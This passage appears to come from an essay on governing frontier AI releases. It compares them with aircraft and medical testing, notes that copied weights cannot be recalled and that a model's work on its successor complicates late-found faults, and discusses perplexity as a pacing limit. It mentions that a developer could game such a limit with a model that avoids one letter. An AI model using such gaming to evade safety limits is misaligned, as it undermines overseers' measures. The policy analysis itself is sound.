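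Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes that frontier models, like aeroplanes, should have to pass technical tests, and that authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of any that are unsafe. A release can't always be reversed, though. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as the military could ground the V-22, but it can't recall weights that someone has copied. It also can't easily undo the work a model has done on its successor, so if a fault is found late, the company has to suspect both models. Waiting before using a new model for research gives testers a chance to find faults before the model works on its successor.

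Doctors and flight engineers also know what to measure, such as dose-limiting toxicity or damping, while AI developers are still looking for a comparable measure. Pachocki suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better predictions. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that he acknowledges it is hard to compare between companies, misses improvements made after pretraining, and doesn't correspond to any particular danger. They add that a company could cheat, for instance by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, whose score on ordinary text would be worse than its abilities warrant. They would still accept a perplexity limit as one measure among several.
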